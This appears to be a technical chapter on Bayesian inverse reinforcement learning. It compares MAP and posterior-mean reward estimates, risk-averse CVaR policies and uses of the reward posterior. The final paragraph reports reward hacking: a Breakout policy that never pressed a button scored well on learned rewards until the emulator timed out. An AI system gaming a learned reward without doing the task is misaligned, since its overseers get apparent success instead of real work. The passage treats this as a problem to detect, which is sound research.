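Suppose the demonstrator in stop-or-go goes three times and stops once, with β = 2 and x uniform between −1 and 1. The posterior density of x peaks at x = 0.55, where the probability of going, p, is 3/4. We could also describe the same uncertainty using p, which determines x exactly. As with ValueWalk's determinant, this change of variable multiplies the density by a correction factor, here proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). The density of p is then proportional to p², which peaks at the largest possible value, p = 0.88, or x = 1.

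The two analysts have the same prior, data and beliefs, but their MAP estimates are 0.55 and 1. They agree that the expected return from going is 0.38, because an expected return depends on the probabilities and not on the labels. They would also agree on the median of x.

The same thing happens when a sampler works with action values. The determinant differs between reward optimality regions, by a factor of up to 19 in the two-room world, so the highest point of the density over rewards can belong to a different policy from the highest point of the density over action values. Finding the MAP reward from ValueWalk's output therefore requires removing the determinant first, while averaging the sampled rewards needs no correction.

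### Finding the MAP reward by gradient ascent

The MAP reward is much easier to find than the posterior mean, which needs a long run of samples. Choi and Kim's algorithm climbs the posterior by repeatedly adding a small multiple of its gradient to the current reward. The gradient exists except at rewards where two policies are both optimal.

With a standard normal prior on x, β = 2 and three "go" choices, the slope of the log posterior is 6(1 − P(go)) − x. Starting from x = 0 with a step size of 0.2, gradient ascent moves the estimate to 0.60, 0.76, 0.82 and 0.85, approaching the peak at 0.88. Each step needs the optimal policy for the current reward and a matrix inversion, unless a cached policy is still optimal. Caching made the method 1.5 to 4.2 times faster in the reported tests.

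The printed update rule follows the gradient of the posterior density, but a program should follow the gradient of its logarithm. With 500 recorded choices among four actions, the likelihood of random behaviour is about 10⁻³⁰¹, close to the smallest positive number that standard computer arithmetic can represent, and its gradient would be too small to be useful.

When the posterior has several peaks, the method finds the one whose slope it starts on. In the door example, a search that starts with a slightly higher reward for the first prize ends at (1.53, 0), and its output does not show that there is a second peak of the same height. Choi and Kim acknowledge that their method may find only a local optimum, but argue that such optima generally lie in the optimality region of a policy consistent with the data.

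*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses the MAP estimate, for computational reasons rather than because the peak is the best summary of the posterior. Its model jointly infers the demonstrator's reward and beliefs about the environment. The paper notes that standard approximate methods could compute the full posterior with little change to the approach.

### The 2011 gridworld experiments

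Choi and Kim tested both estimates on grids of 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 cells, divided into square regions with one unknown weight each. The agent moves in four directions, and 30% of its moves go in a random direction. The discount factor is 0.99. Each data set holds ten trajectories of 50 steps from an optimal policy, and the results are averages over ten data sets.

The comparison uses the same softmax likelihood and the same prior for the posterior mean, computed by MCMC, and the MAP reward, found by gradient ascent. The prior is either uniform or the Gaussian from which the true weights were drawn. Weight error is the Euclidean distance from the true weights, and value loss is how much worse the learned policy is than the expert's.

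| | 24 × 24, 36 weights | 24 × 24, 144 weights | 32 × 32, 64 weights | 32 × 32, 256 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight error, Gaussian prior: mean | 0.86 | 1.36 | 0.98 | 1.71 |
| Weight error, Gaussian prior: MAP | 0.83 | 1.30 | 0.94 | 1.62 |
| Value loss, Gaussian prior: mean | 2.21 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Value loss, Gaussian prior: MAP | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Weight error, uniform prior: mean | 3.27 | 5.67 | 3.78 | 7.89 |
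| Weight error, uniform prior: MAP | 4.45 | 8.46 | 5.68 | 10.50 |
| Value loss, uniform prior: mean | 1.38 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 2.24 |
| Value loss, uniform prior: MAP | 0.13 | 0.57 | 1.63 | 1.34 |

Choi and Kim write that MAP was "consistently better" on both measures, but their results support this only for the Gaussian prior. With that prior, MAP does better in all eight comparisons, though several are close and the table gives no standard errors. With the uniform prior, the posterior mean has the smaller weight error in all four problems, and its value loss on the 32 × 32 grid with 64 weights is 0.35, against 1.63 for MAP. We would expect MAP's large weight errors from the stop-or-go example, since a flat prior lets the posterior's peak move towards the bounds.

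By Theorem 3, the exact posterior mean has the lowest possible value loss on average if the demonstrator follows the softmax model and the prior is correct. MAP's lower losses under the Gaussian prior are therefore surprising, and must come from chance variation across the ten data sets, a likelihood that does not match the demonstrator, or a chain that had not converged.

The likelihood does not match the expert's behavior, because the expert is optimal and the model assigns probability to mistakes. The paper does not report β, so we can't tell how large the mismatch is.

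There are also signs that the chains had not converged. Choi and Kim give the variance of the true weights as 0.1, but their results fit a standard deviation of 0.1 much better. With 576 weights, a variance of 0.1 would give the true weight vector a length of about 7.6, and the MAP error of 2.40 would be implausibly small for an estimate from 500 recorded choices. A standard deviation of 0.1 gives a length of 2.4, almost exactly the MAP error.

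If that reading is right, estimating every weight as zero would give errors of about 0.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.6 in the table's four problems. The posterior mean has larger errors in all four, even with the correct prior. With a correct model, an exact posterior mean should do at least as well as the prior mean, which is zero. MAP also does no better than the zero estimate, so the weight errors are weak evidence about either method.

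A single random draw from the uniform prior would miss the true weights by about 3.5, 7.0, 4.7 and 9.4, and the reported errors for the posterior mean are 80% to 93% as large. This also suggests that the chain had barely left a random starting point, since a long chain would average the poorly determined weights towards zero and bring the error well below that of a random draw. The evidence is not conclusive, because a converged posterior could also put many weights far from zero.

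Choi and Kim report no chain lengths or convergence checks for this comparison. For the problems with 576 and 1,024 weights, they report MAP results but none for the posterior mean. Their timing plots cover 80 seconds of computation for 36 weights and 800 seconds for 144. The sampler took much longer to converge than the gradient method, and the gap widened as the number of weights grew. The experiments suggest that when computing time is limited, a nearly exact MAP reward can be more useful than a poorly estimated mean. They are weaker evidence about which would perform better if both were exact.

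### The car race and Breakout

The car-race experiment compares the two estimates on two simulated drivers, and convergence is less of a concern because there are only five weights. The slow driver likes low speed and dislikes leaving the track, and both estimates recovered its behaviour. The fast driver has a weight of 1 on the goal, 0.1 on high speed and 0 on everything else. Each of ten data sets contains five trajectories.

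| Fast driver | Weight on goal | Weight on high speed | Steps to goal | Steps at high speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights and expert | 1.00 | 0.10 | 20.4 | 12.4 |
| Posterior mean | 0.96 | 0.32 | 33.0 | 22.2 |
| MAP | 1.00 | 0.29 | 24.8 | 16.0 |

The driver learned from the MAP estimate behaves significantly more like the expert than the one learned from the posterior mean. Yet both estimates put about three times too much weight on speed, and they differ from each other by much less than either differs from the true weights. A small change in the weights made the learned driver linger at high speed, so the result depends on how close the two estimates are to a boundary where the optimal policy changes.

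The paper does not report how much return either policy loses under the true weights. The extra ten steps at high speed are worth about 1 before discounting, as much as reaching the goal once. Theorem 3 concerns only the loss of return, not how closely a policy matches the expert's behavior.

Brown and Niekum provide a rare comparison on a large problem, the Atari game Breakout, using a posterior from ranked trajectories. They trained one policy on the mean reward and another on the MAP reward, both with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The MAP policy had a slightly higher average game score (420 against 393) and a far higher average return over the sampled reward functions (2,030 against 88).

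That second figure is odd, because the MAP policy should not beat the mean-reward policy by a factor of 23 on average return over the samples. The rewards are linear in the sampled weights, so this average equals the return under the mean reward, which the mean-reward policy was trained to maximise. PPO evidently stopped far from the best policy for the mean reward, perhaps because it discounts later rewards and the MAP policy's games were nine times as long. In problems of this size, planning quality can matter more than the choice between the two estimates.

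### Policies that avoid the worst cases

Planning for only the posterior mean or the MAP reward ignores how badly the policy might do under other possible rewards. After three "go" choices in stop-or-go, the mean of x is 0.56, so going looks attractive, but x averages −0.18 over the worst tenth of the posterior. A learner for whom a bad outcome would be disastrous might prefer to stop.

The usual name for the average over the worst cases is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It differs from value at risk, which is the threshold where the worst cases begin and ignores how bad they are beyond it. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose choosing the policy that maximises

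λ × (expected return) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR of the return),

with both terms taken over the reward posterior. At λ = 1 this is Theorem 3, and at λ = 0 only the worst cases count. In the stop-or-go example, the learner goes if λ is above about 0.24.

For a finite MDP with known transitions, a linear programme can optimise the CVaR objective. Its main variables are the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state, and its constraints balance the visits into and out of every state. Each sampled reward function adds a variable for how far the policy's return under that reward falls below a threshold, which is optimised along with the policy. Dividing each action's visits in a state by that state's total gives the policy, which may be random. Optimising value at risk instead is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. *Policy Gradient Bayesian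 Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the CVaR objective to continuous problems with unknown transitions, where the linear programme cannot be used.

Comparing policies by their raw returns in the worst cases can be misleading. In a process that never ends, the demonstrations can't determine the overall level of the rewards, so the worst tenth of the posterior consists largely of reward functions with a low level. A low level reduces every policy's return, so it doesn't help choose between them. Brown and colleagues offer an alternative objective that measures each policy's return relative to the demonstrator's under the same sampled reward, so that the overall level cancels.

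Bajgar and colleagues (2026) measured the losses and gains from risk aversion in the 100 random gridworlds described in the previous section. For each method, they computed one policy that maximises the mean return under that method's posterior and another that maximises the average return in the worst tenth. They scaled the returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy for the true reward scores 100. The last two columns show how every policy performs on ValueWalk's samples.

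| Policy | Return under the true reward | Expected return under the posterior | Average return in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, risk-averse | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, risk-averse | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, risk-averse | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

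ValueWalk's mean policy has the higher expected return, as Theorem 3 implies, and its risk-averse policy does better in the worst tenth, as expected. But the risk-averse policy gains only 2.2 points there and loses 4.4 points of expected return. Under the true reward the two are practically equal, with standard errors of 1.8 and 1.3. The scale comes from the true reward, but the posterior also includes rewards that give higher returns, so scores can exceed 100 and the columns are not directly comparable.

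For QVIRL, risk aversion lowers expected return by 16.8 points and raises return in the worst tenth by 0.7, which suggests that its approximate posterior is less accurate in the tail than near the mean. AVRIL improves greatly with risk aversion but remains far behind, and its overconfident reward distribution is a poor basis for identifying the worst cases.

The optimal policy for the true reward does badly under the posterior, especially in the worst tenth, because it passes through cells that the demonstrations never reached and that the observer has good reason to think might have low rewards. Those cells are in fact safe, but a learner that didn't know this would be reckless to enter them.

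The experiment does not include a MAP policy. For QVIRL and AVRIL, the MAP reward would equal the posterior mean, because both methods approximate the reward posterior with a normal distribution. The mean and mode of the exact posterior also approach each other as data accumulates in the common case of a Gaussian prior, rewards that depend on the action, and a softmax demonstrator with known β. With unlimited choices in every state, this posterior is a normal distribution on the flat set of rewards that fit those choices. In the two-room world, the "Gaussian compromise" is therefore both the mean and the MAP reward.

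### When to keep the whole posterior

By Theorem 3, an analyst who only needs a policy with the highest expected return can average the reward samples, plan once with the mean reward, and discard the samples. The analyst can reuse the mean reward if the transitions change. Several other tasks require the samples themselves.

Reward functions sampled from the posterior can be used to bound how bad a given policy might be. Brown and Niekum compute the policy's loss under each sample and sort the losses. To bound the 95th percentile with 95% confidence from 1,000 samples, they take the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th to allow for sampling error.

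The formula assumes independent samples. If 1,000 correlated draws amount to only 100 effective samples, the allowance should be larger, and the equivalent choice is the 99th of 100. The bound also depends on β. When demonstrators took a random action 20% of the time, bounds computed with β = 50 often fell below the true loss, while β values between 1 and 10 gave accurate bounds.

The method was tested on policies from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm in 200 random 9 × 9 gridworlds. The average gap between the bound and the true loss was 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. An earlier theoretical bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match the 0.94 figure. The method can check any policy, including one derived from the MAP reward, so it is reasonable to choose a policy with MAP and check it with the posterior.

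The samples can also rank policies that someone else supplies. In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum gave the method one demonstration of safe driving and three candidate drivers. The 95th-percentile bound on the loss was 0.85 for a driver that avoided collisions and kept to the right-hand lane, 1.09 for one that stayed on the road but ignored other cars, and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound that compared only how often each feature occurred ranked the safe driver last, because that driver spent its time in different lanes from the demonstrator.

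The full posterior also helps in deciding what to ask next. In the door example, a learner that planned for the mean reward would take the sure payment of 1. A learner that knew the prizes' values would earn 1.70 on average, so finding out which prize the demonstrator keeps could raise the learner's expected reward by up to 0.70. The mean reward of (0.77, 0.77) doesn't show this, because it would be the same if each prize were certainly worth 0.77, and then asking about them would gain nothing.

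Brown and colleagues use this idea in their active learning method. The robot follows the policy that is optimal for the MAP reward. It uses the posterior samples to estimate how much that policy might lose from each possible starting state, and asks for a demonstration from the state where the estimate is highest. It stops asking when the highest estimate falls below a threshold the user sets. When the robot instead showed whole trajectories for a person to criticise, choosing each query took 0.01 seconds, against 866 seconds for a rival method based on information gain. The rival method learned more from each query, but a person is unlikely to wait 14 minutes between questions.

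A learner also needs the posterior to keep learning, since the old posterior becomes the prior when new demonstrations arrive. A stored mean or MAP reward can't replace it, because it doesn't show which directions in reward space the earlier demonstrations determined and which they left uncertain.

Keeping the posterior samples does not protect against a flaw they all share. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, propose using the posterior to detect reward hacking, where a policy scores well on the learned reward without doing the task. But in the earlier Brown and Niekum experiments, a policy that never pressed a button kept the game running until the emulator timed out after 99,994 steps. If the learned rewards are slightly positive at every step, such a policy can look good under the posterior.
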